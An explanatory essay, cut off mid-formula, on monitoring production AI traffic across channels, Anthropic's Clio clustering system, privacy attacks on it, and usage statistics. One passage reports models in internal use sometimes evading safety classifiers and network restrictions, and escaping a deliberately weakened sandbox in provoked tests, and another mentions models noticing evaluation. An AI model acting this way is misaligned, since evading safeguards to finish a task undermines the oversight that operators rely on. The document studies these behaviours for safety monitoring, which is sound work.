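# Monitoring live AI traffic as a complement to testing one default configuration before release

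## Channels, test configurations and production traffic

A company that develops a large language model usually sells access to it through several channels at once. A *channel* is a route by which users reach the model, such as a chat app or an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model). Each channel has its own product, users, safeguards and data rules. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same for every user, but most of what surrounds them can change. A *configuration* is everything around the weights that shapes the model's behaviour: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), tools, reasoning settings, memory, and filters on inputs and outputs.

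Before releasing a model, developers run most of their safety tests in one or a few set-ups, usually the *default configuration*. After release, they can also study *production traffic*, meaning the prompts, responses and tool calls from real use. If a risk appears only in some channels, developers may first see it in this traffic.

AI companies already offer their models through many channels. OpenAI offers its newest models in ChatGPT Work, in the coding product Codex and through the API, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 on its own platforms and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. It also offers the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that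 Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, the safety report that accompanies a release, describes the pair as "two configurations" of one model.

### One request in four channels

Suppose the manager of a medical clinic writes: "Could someone get into our booking server without a password? Show me how." This example and the four products below are invented.

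In a consumer app, the company's system prompt comes before the manager's sentence. The model has no information about the server, so it can give only general advice. A classifier (a second model that looks for one kind of rule-breaking) checks the exchange and may block it. What happens after a block depends on the product. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2's filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. For biology requests, the substitute is Opus 5. A user who selects one model may therefore get a reply from another.

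When a programmer sends the same sentence in a bare API call, the model receives no system prompt or memory of earlier chats unless the programmer's own software adds them. The provider sees one paying account, which may serve a single programmer or fifty thousand customers of an app that the provider has never looked at.

The clinic's IT contractor uses an enterprise agent with access to the source code, a command line and the live server. Here the sentence is an instruction to act, and the model can read the code, find a flaw, write a script and run it against a machine that holds patient records. The agent could mistakenly take down the booking system or break into the wrong server, which would do more harm than a bad paragraph in the chat app. The contractor may also have zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing, with stated exceptions.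 The provider may then have nothing to review later.

Finally, an analyst at a public health agency asks the same question of a model on a closed government network. The agency has vetted its staff, and the provider has loosened the filters for defensive work. The model writes a working exploit that the consumer app would have blocked. This may well be the right outcome, since the analyst's job is to find the vulnerability. If it isn't, the developer will find out only if the agency reports it, because the agency keeps the logs.

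### What a test before release measures

A *static test* has a fixed set of prompts, a chosen configuration and a score. In one example from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards, using adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. It reported the share of attacks that Astra refused. OpenAI also ran a test that isn't static in this sense, in which attackers read Astra's replies and adjust over several turns. Astra passes that test only if it withstands all *n* of the attacker's attempts. OpenAI still chose the configuration for this test, although the prompts vary.

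Anthropic is unusually explicit about which configurations it tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the main harmlessness tests both on the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, with a nearly final system prompt. Anthropic (2026) uses the same two set-ups for the later models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its test results. Some results differ considerably between the two set-ups.

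| Model and measure | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5: harmless replies to harmful single requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Opus 5: refusals of legitimate single requests | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5: appropriate behaviour throughout child-safety conversations | 86% | 99% |
| Sonnet 5.5: acknowledging other political viewpoints | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| Haiku 5.5: appropriate behaviour throughout election conversations | 99% | 98% |

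The child-safety row matters most. The model failed in one in seven simulated conversations on the API, compared with about one in a hundred on claude.ai, and the margins of error (4 and 2 percentage points) are far too small to explain the gap. Anthropic attributes the failures to the model's willingness to accept innocent framings, such as a request for research on grooming tactics presented as prevention. It added instructions to the claude.ai system prompt to address this, and it urges API developers to add comparable safeguards if their users may include minors or bad actors. Testing before release found this channel-specific risk because Anthropic ran the same test in both channels.

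Some of the difference between the API and claude.ai could come from extended reasoning, because Anthropic pooled API runs with it switched on and off, whereas Opus 5 always reasons first on claude.ai. The app also does not always score better. Haiku 5.5 did about equally well in both settings on elections, and Opus 5 refused roughly five times as many legitimate requests on claude.ai as on the API, though both rates were tiny. A company that builds a tutoring service or a companion app on the API will normally write its own system prompt, and Anthropic's two columns include no measurement of that product.

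Both columns also leave out the real-time monitoring that Anthropic applies in production. OpenAI leaves out such monitoring in most of its content tests too, because it says the model's underlying behaviour should meet its safety bar. This seems to me to be sensible engineering practice.

A developer needs to know how the model behaves when its filters fail. Both companies also test some safeguards. OpenAI ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place, and Anthropic had outside testers attack Opus 5's cyber filters. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours attacking the filters and completed one of the set tasks.

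Tests of dangerous capability need a different set-up, because the aim is to find the most a model can do. In its account of the cyber results that put Astra at the company's "Critical" level, OpenAI notes that the results shown reflect a form of access called Daybreak Blue, not "the default production configuration" that ordinary customers get. They are evidence of what a trusted user could do with Astra, but much weaker evidence of what a ChatGPT subscriber would receive.

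Developers also apply results from one configuration to another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that training has put into the weights, but weaker for anything that depends on the prompt, the tools or the filters.

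Even for a single configuration, a test score may be a poor predictor of real-world behaviour. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the journalist Kumari describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argues that a model's refusal rate and its answers to isolated prompts can be a poor guide to what it does in actual use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also complicates prediction. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

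### Three ways a channel can change risk

Different channels can bring different users and tasks. Claude.ai admits only adults, while a homework helper built on the API may serve children. The risk would differ even if both used the same weights and system prompt. A tester can write prompts in a child's voice, but only if they anticipate that children might use the product.

A channel can also bring a different configuration. The table above measures the effect of configuration, since both columns come from the same test sets and involve no real users. Tools are also part of the configuration, and they change both the kind of harm and its likelihood, as with the clinic's agent.

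A channel can also bring different safeguards. Filters are part of the configuration, but they deserve separate treatment because developers switch them off for many tests, vary them by customer and retune them between versions. In early testing across claude.ai and two of Anthropic's agent products, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks cannot confirm this by itself, since a filter that had stopped catching real attacks would also block less. Some safeguards, such as identity checks, bans, human review and the records that make review possible, act on people and accounts instead of text.

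In live traffic, channels differ in several ways at once. If a provider finds more misuse on its API than in its app, the cause could be the customers, the missing system prompt or the weaker filters, and the provider cannot tell which from the count alone. Testing has an advantage here because testers can hold the prompts fixed and change one setting, which is hard to do through monitoring.

### Three uses of production traffic

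*Aggregate analysis* examines a large body of conversations to find which topics they cover, how common each topic is, and how the topics differ between groups. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's tool for this, Clio, which groups conversations into high-level topic clusters. Because the analysis comes after the conversations, it can't prevent harm in them, but the developer can act on the results, for example by building a guardrail for a use that nobody had expected.

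*Abuse detection* examines individual requests, sessions and accounts to reach a decision about a particular one. It can act before harm occurs. If one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. This changes the configuration, so a test run with safeguards off never exercises the changed version. Anthropic also looks for abuse later by summarising individual interactions and analysing the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. This can expose an influence operation whose individual messages look harmless.

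Monitoring coverage can vary by channel. Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material on its "first-party products", a term that excludes cloud resellers. OpenAI monitors for misbehaviour by the model as well as by users, and has added such monitoring to all tool use in Astra's external deployment. That description does not cover chat without tools.

*Test sets built from real conversations* use past exchanges to score a model that may not be public yet. The scores come too late for the people in those conversations but before the new model's users are harmed. What the scores mean depends on which conversations are chosen. OpenAI built Astra's "Production Benchmarks" around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Its Deployment Simulation replays a representative sample of recent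 ChatGPT conversations with the candidate model. The simulation cannot measure behavior rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to check how much legitimate defensive work Opus 5's filters would block.

### The question for each case

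Each case of monitoring raises the questions of what the developer or outsider saw, in which channel, and whether a test before release could have found it. A test may have missed a problem because nobody ran it in the right configuration, because the behaviour was too rare to appear in the number of prompts used, or because the harm depended on what real people did over time. More testing would cover a missing configuration fairly easily, but it would do much less to reveal harms that depend on how real people behave.

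Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Opus 5 before release is a small example, although this was not strictly production traffic. Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately, in each case to finish the user's task. Anthropic puts the rate at under 0.01% of monitored completions, comparable to that of Mythos 5. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and completions were independent, a test of 1,000 ordinary completions would have about a 10% chance of showing even one case (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095), and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 completions.

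Testers can study a rare behaviour by provoking it. Anthropic later ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with the rate of under 0.01% found by monitoring. The gap is very large, though the two figures count different things and the behaviours only partly overlap. The provoked test could establish that the model was capable of such behaviour, but estimating how often it happened in ordinary work required monitoring.

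## Clio: summarising conversations without reading them

A developer can count a misbehaviour in live traffic only after somebody has thought to look for it. Staff could look for unexpected misbehaviour by reading conversations, but users send millions of messages a day, and many are private or distressing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's alternative, in which Claude summarises a large sample of conversations, software groups the summaries, and an analyst sees only descriptions of the groups.

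### From one conversation to a labelled cluster

Suppose Marta Kowal, a tenant in Leeds, tells Claude that her landlord, Orchard Lettings, is keeping £600 of her deposit for a carpet stain that was there when she moved in, and asks for a letter. Marta, the firm and the cluster her conversation joins are invented, but the steps come from the 2024 paper.

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. It can pick conversations directly, so that each has the same chance, or it can pick individual replies and then remove duplicate conversations, which favours long ones. Under the second method, a conversation with twelve replies is roughly twelve times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. An analyst can also narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns US politics.

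The next step extracted *facets*, which are attributes of a conversation. A program counted some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude 3 Haiku (a small, cheap model of the time) read the transcript and answered a question, such as what the user was asking for overall. Anthropic's instructions limited the answer to two sentences in English and ruled out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including the names of people and places. For Marta the answer might be: "The user asked for a letter disputing a landlord's deduction from a rental deposit."

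A separate model turns this sentence into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k*-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It places *k* centres, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group. Marta's sentence ends up in a group of 141 about deposits, including some from people who wrote in Polish or Spanish. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they could help an abuser work out how much traffic he could send without forming a group of his own.

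Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Accounts matter because one letting agent could produce 141 conversations. If the minimums were 50 conversations and 20 accounts, Marta's cluster, which comes from 128 people, would stay.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the cluster. It received 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, perhaps about landlords who won't do repairs. It then wrote a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, such as "Draft letters disputing deductions from rental deposits".

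A model then rates the privacy of the title and description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and Clio removes any cluster with a lower rating. Marta's cluster gets a 5. If hundreds of tenants had complained about Orchard Lettings and the firm's name had ended up in the title, the model would have rated the cluster 2 and Clio would have removed it.

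A big sample produces thousands of cluster titles, so Clio groups the clusters too. Claude proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best and renames the categories to match their contents. At each level up, the number of clusters is multiplied by (*n*_top / *n*_base)^(1/(*L* − 1)), where *n*_base is the number of clusters at the bottom, *n*_top the number at the top and *L* the number of levels. For 1,000 clusters, ten top categories and three levels, this factor is (10/1000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has 100 categories. Marta's cluster might sit under "Resolve housing and tenancy disputes", and that under "Help with legal and administrative matters". The analyst can browse this tree and colour it by another facet, such as language, but can't open Marta's conversation.

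### The validation of 2024

Anthropic tested Clio in late 2024 with models that are now several generations old. In the main test, the team chose 20 topics, had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages, and ran the conversations through Clio. Clio formed its clusters without the list of topics, and Claude then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

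Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 harmful topics such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which may have spoiled some of the test conversations as well as the summaries.

These results are good, but the task was fairly easy because each topic had about a thousand conversations and Claude was summarising text that Claude had written. The test is weak evidence of whether Clio would pick out a use that appears in thirty conversations out of a million. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

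Staff also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main failure was leaving out some topics from long conversations that covered several. In the average cluster, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong.

To test privacy, the team ran the auditor on a sample of Claude.ai conversations (5,000 according to the text, 25,000 according to a table in the appendix). It gave a 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries. None of the cluster descriptions scored 3 or below. The auditor was both the safeguard and the measuring instrument, so a kind of leak that it couldn't recognise would have passed through the pipeline and also been missing from the results. The team checked the auditor separately on 1,237 examples, and it classified 98% correctly. But the team had made the unsafe examples by adding invented private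 details, such as names and addresses, to harmless descriptions, and a name is much easier to spot than a revealing combination of ordinary facts.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for extracting facets. The estimate assumes about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, so long agent sessions would cost more.

### The 2026 version

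Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates frontier models), design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts, but not the conversations themselves.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) is more cautious about accuracy than the original paper. The 2024 accuracy figures came from questions about a conversation's topic, and Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong, Claude will find something wrong in every conversation. The prompts that name the clusters also slightly favour descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed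 legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and free-form clusters for showing what each category contains. That seems right, and it means a cluster title about a harm is only a reason to investigate further.

Mistakes are also hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. Anthropic had the outside groups try out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Anthropic withdrew all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading categories. The test data didn't resemble real use, which is a small version of the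 problem that production monitoring is meant to solve.

### Safety uses

Anthropic's safety staff use a different version of Clio. It has no minimum group sizes or privacy audit, and instead protects privacy by limiting who has access. A small number of authorised people can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic's customer help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, also discloses this version.

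The clearest successes involve coordination between accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that in late September 2024 staff found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Each request was acceptable by itself, but the cluster stood out because many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed the accounts before removing them, as Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

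A test before release would have been very unlikely to find the spam network. The model did nothing wrong in any single conversation, so a tester reading its replies would have passed them all. The violation was in who sent the requests and how often, which can be observed only once real accounts are using the model.

The evidence from launches and elections is weaker. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. The company reports that this helped it refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, but names no harm that its earlier tests had missed. Before the 2024 US elections, staff screened for political conversations and clustered them. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which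 Anthropic's rules already prohibited. Clio was useful for finding instances of a known problem, but the paper presents these exercises as a search for unknown ones.

Clio has also been useful for checking other safeguards. Anthropic had Claude score each of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. It then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that its existing safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but the clusters where they disagreed were more interesting.

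The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation of it. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. They wrongly flagged job-seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, apparently because CVs contain a lot of personal information. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and Dungeons & Dragons players' discussions of monsters' combat statistics.

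Anthropic could have found most of these errors before release if it had thought to look for them. Testers could translate prompts that a classifier already catches, or run the classifier on a thousand CVs, but the idea for such tests came from live traffic. Because Anthropic treated Claude's scores as the truth, a harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked would count as agreement. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what he wanted, since the model may have refused.

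### Why the safeguards give no guarantee

The privacy objection applies to the research version, whose results Anthropic shares widely. A minimum group size determines which clusters appear but doesn't restrict the wording of their descriptions, so a description of 141 conversations could still repeat a detail from one. Clio relies on one model to leave such details out and another to detect any that remain. Both may work nearly always, but there is no proven upper limit on how often they fail, and the rate could change with the next model. Tamkin and colleagues say that rich text descriptions make formal guarantees hard to apply.

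In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could learn a person's disease from Clio's cluster descriptions. They built a local copy of Clio and hid invented medical conversations, one at a time, among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The simulated attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the sample, and could read the finished descriptions. With Claude models in the pipeline, the attacker identified the disease for 39% of 100 targets, compared with 22% for a model guessing from the same facts without the descriptions. The attacker did better against pipelines built on other model families, succeeding up to 81% of the time with Qwen.

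The attacker did better still by answering only when it found a matching description. With Claude, every such answer was correct. The share of targets exposed this way fell as the sample grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it was 26% among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

Clio's auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions that gave away a disease across the four model families. It gave more than half of them the top score, and its stated reasons were that they contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. Annamalai and colleagues count these descriptions as leakage because an acquaintance could combine those facts to recognise someone. Their complaint seems fair, because Clio's prompts focus on names and contact details but the Clio paper's own definition of private information is broader.

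It is less clear how much this matters for the live system. The targets were synthetic, and real studies sample more than 100,000 conversations from a much larger stream, so an attacker would have to plant a great many to be sure that any were sampled. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, partly because it publishes a study's time window only afterwards. It also gave a privacy lab at Imperial College London two weeks to re-identify users from the three data sets of 2026. The lab identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

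Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed an outsider working from published data. A researcher with access to a study's design, or somebody close to one, could know much more. They are right that the audit didn't test this, but it is still decent evidence about the three released data sets. Anthropic staff had also read the cluster descriptions in those data sets one by one.

### Differential privacy

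*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about any one record. Take two data sets, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one of them includes Marta's conversation. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ,

and the same holds with *x* and *x′* exchanged. Her conversation can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. The procedure achieves this by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more of it.

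*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built at Google and modelled on Clio. Urania adds noise when it places the cluster centres. It also adds noise to each cluster's size before comparing it with the minimum, so that one conversation can't reliably decide whether a cluster appears. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the cluster's description using only the most frequent keywords. For Marta's cluster, it might receive "tenancy", "deposit" and "letter". It never sees her conversation or a summary of it, so it can't repeat private details from them even if it follows instructions badly.

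The total ε is the sum of the ε values of the separate steps. Liu and colleagues tried four settings on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. The totals below include an ε of 1 for building the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Limit on the factor e^ε | Share of topics recovered |
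| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | none | none | 0.907 |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | about 24 million | 0.723 |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | about 1.2 million | 0.461 |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | about 3,000 | 0.271 |
| "High privacy" | 5 | about 150 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. The remaining descriptions were no worse than the ordinary ones. A model that compared them chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, although in a separate test it scored both kinds below 1.4 out of 5. The main drawback is that most topics are lost, and Liu and colleagues could not determine which kinds of conversation disappear first.

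A worst-case limit of 24 million is almost no guarantee, but even weak noise can spoil a real attack. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at ε = 25, with Claude models, accuracy on the cases the attacker chose to answer fell from 100% to 48%. At ε = 50, it was 65%. They also point out that the guarantee covers a single conversation, so someone who has discussed her illness with a chatbot forty times gets much weaker protection.

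Google has since used Urania on a real product. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) studies conversations in which people generate and edit images, and says the method's advantage is that it does not depend on a model redacting perfectly. *SHIP* (2026) proposes another private method and compares five that offer strict guarantees, including Urania. None of these methods could replace Anthropic's safety version, because differential privacy hides whether any particular conversation was in the data, and a person investigating abuse needs to find particular conversations.

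### Which channels Clio covers

The results published in 2024 cover only the Free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, not the Team and Enterprise plans or the API. For safety investigations, Anthropic also ran Clio on a subset of its first-party API traffic, which does not include traffic through cloud resellers. It excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention.

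Coverage of consumer products has since widened. Anthropic has published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. METR's study in the 2026 pilot also used Claude Code sessions, but only from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot again had no Team, Enterprise or API data. The Anthropic Economic Index, a separate series of studies, does compare the consumer app with the API.

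A channel that Clio covers can still be too small to show up in its results. In a hypothetical run of 250,000 conversations with a minimum cluster size of 50, 98% come from a general chat app and 2% from a tutoring app for teenagers. In each app, one conversation in 200 is about hiding an eating disorder from parents, which gives 1,225 in the chat app and 25 in the tutoring app. If the 25 form their own cluster, perhaps because teenagers phrase things differently, Clio drops it or, in the 2026 version, may merge it with other small clusters under a vaguer title. If they join the 1,225, the cluster's title is accurate but doesn't show that some of the conversations came from the tutoring app.

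Splitting the large cluster by channel would not reveal the count for the tutoring app, because Anthropic also suppresses any overlap between categories that falls below the minimum number of users. The small channel has to be sampled separately. If the use appears in one conversation in 200, the sample would need about 10,000 conversations from the tutoring app to reach a minimum of 50. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it would raise its minimums "substantially". A minimum of 200 would require 40,000 conversations, and a small product may not have that many in the period under study.

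## The consumer app and the API compared: the Anthropic Economic Index

The Clio results that Anthropic published in 2024 covered only its consumer app. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people use Claude for, has also covered the API since September 2025. Anthropic compiles it to inform researchers and policymakers about the economy, not to look for harm. But because it applies the same labels to app and API traffic, it shows in fair detail how use differs between them.

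### What the samples contain

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025), the first edition with API data, uses a million records from Claude.ai and a million from the API, taken in August 2025. The Claude.ai records are whole conversations by Free and Pro users, excluding any that Anthropic had flagged as possible rule violations. The API records come from customers who make up about half of Anthropic's first-party API traffic. Each API record is a single prompt with its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.

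These choices make the samples a poor basis for comparing misuse. The Claude.ai sample leaves out flagged conversations, and with them much of the most obvious abuse, but Appel and colleagues mention no matching exclusion for the API. Because the samples are the same size, they also don't show how much traffic each channel has.

The Claude.ai sample still included suspected abuse. Utah had 3.78 times as much use as its population would predict, second only to Washington, DC. The team investigated and found that a notable part of Utah's activity might be coordinated abuse, although they believe it did not drive their results. As with the spam network that Clio exposed, the clue was a pattern of use, in this case an implausible amount in one place. The edition breaks down only Claude.ai traffic by location, so a similar cluster of API accounts would not have stood out in this way.

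### What people do in each channel

Claude labelled each record with a task from O*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks. It also labelled how the user and the model divided the work. In *automation*, the user hands over a task, outright or with some feedback along the way. In *augmentation*, the user learns from Claude, develops something with it over several turns, or asks it to check existing work.

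| Share of records, August 2025 | Claude.ai | First-party API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and mathematics | 36% | 44% |
| Office and administrative support | 8% | 10% |
| Education and libraries | 12.3% | 3.6% |
| Arts, entertainment and media | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| Physical, life and social science | 7% | 7% |
| Automation | about 50% | 77% |
| Augmentation | about 50% | 12% |

The task mix is more similar than one might expect. Coding leads in both channels, and the largest relative difference is in education.

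Some of the API's smaller uses matter disproportionately for safety. Web security assessment and related work made up 2.3% of the API sample, and processing business and recruitment data made up 1.9%. An error in the second group could keep a job applicant who has never used Claude from getting an interview. Testers could write prompts about screening CVs without traffic data, but knowing that customers already do this at scale is a good reason to prioritize such tests.

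The difference in automation is much larger, and the task mix doesn't explain it. Automation was the more common pattern for 97% of task types in the API, compared with 47% on Claude.ai. However, Appel and colleagues counted a category as zero when privacy rules hid its size, which could make a task look more one-sided than it was. A single prompt and response may also contain less evidence of collaboration than a whole conversation. The result varies with the labelling model too. On the same Claude.ai data, automation came to 49% with Sonnet 4 and 45% with the older Sonnet 3.7. These problems probably can't explain a gap of nearly 30 points in automation, but they make its exact size uncertain.

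Delegation changes who can catch a mistake. A person using Claude.ai usually reads the answer before acting on it. In the API, the output often goes straight to a customer or another program, so a wrong answer may travel further before anyone notices. But the delegation label doesn't show how serious a mistake would be or whether staff at the business using the API check the work later. For example, a program that sorts product reviews by topic is fully automated, but its mistakes do almost no harm.

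### How the comparison changed in 2026

The balance on Claude.ai has since shifted slightly towards collaboration. In the January 2026 edition, based on November 2025 data, Anthropic (2026) classified just over half of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation, while automation still dominated the API. In the March edition, based on data from 5–12 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation had again risen slightly on Claude.ai and that automation had fallen sharply in the API.

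The fall in the API is hard to interpret because, by February, Claude Code had come to supply a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. Some of the fall could therefore reflect more coding-agent traffic rather than a change in how other customers used the API.

The mix of uses also changed quickly. On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in November to 19% in February. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12%, partly because of student holidays, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. In the API, the ten most common tasks grew from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February. The shares of two automated uses at least doubled between November and February: sales outreach (including drafting cold emails) and trading (including monitoring markets and proposing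 investments). A developer that chose its API tests from the August data would have had reason to revisit them by February.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also covers two channels, Claude Code and the public API, and draws on millions of interactions. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*, about half of the API's tool calls were for software engineering, and customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent. The longest Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. These figures can't be compared directly, because one counts tool calls by industry and the other measures how long an agent works without stopping. Longer runs give an agent more opportunity to go wrong before a person checks its work, but they are not evidence that it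 goes wrong more often.

### Copilot on phones and computers

Use can also vary within one consumer product. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding enterprise traffic and users signed in with a commercial or educational enterprise account. Software labelled each conversation with a topic and an intent, such as searching for information or getting advice, and recorded whether the user was on a phone or a computer.

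On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour of the day and in every month. On computers, work and technology led, with work ahead between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The mix also changed more on computers, where 20 different combinations of topic and intent entered the monthly top ten over the period, compared with 11 on phones.

A safety team would naturally infer that a test set weighted towards office work underestimates how often bad health advice would reach phone users. The team could fix this before release by adding health questions, but it is less clear how many to add, because the study reports ranks and not shares. The most common of 30 topics might account for 8% of phone conversations or 30%.

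Work on computers is prominent in the sample even though the sample contains no enterprise accounts. People evidently do their jobs in the consumer app, so a company can't assume that workplace risks, such as an employee pasting in confidential client data, are confined to its enterprise product.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that Copilot's personality and capabilities should differ by device, with more empathy and brevity on phones. People already use Copilot differently on different devices, and this change would also give them different configurations. Most people asking about their health would then get the warmer, briefer version, so Microsoft would need to test that version specifically on health questions.

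### Why exposure is not a rate of harm

The Anthropic and Microsoft studies measure *exposure*, or how often situations arise in which something could go wrong. Education tasks were about 3.4 times as common on Claude.ai as in the API sample. If Claude made harmful mistakes in the same fraction of education tasks in both channels, Claude.ai would have about 3.4 times as many such mistakes per 100,000 records. But the fraction might differ, because a tutoring company's system prompt could make mistakes more or less likely, and the task shares don't measure this effect.

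Suppose a developer does measure how often things go wrong. If it reports one figure for all its traffic, that figure is a weighted average:

*r* = Σ *w*_k *r*_k,

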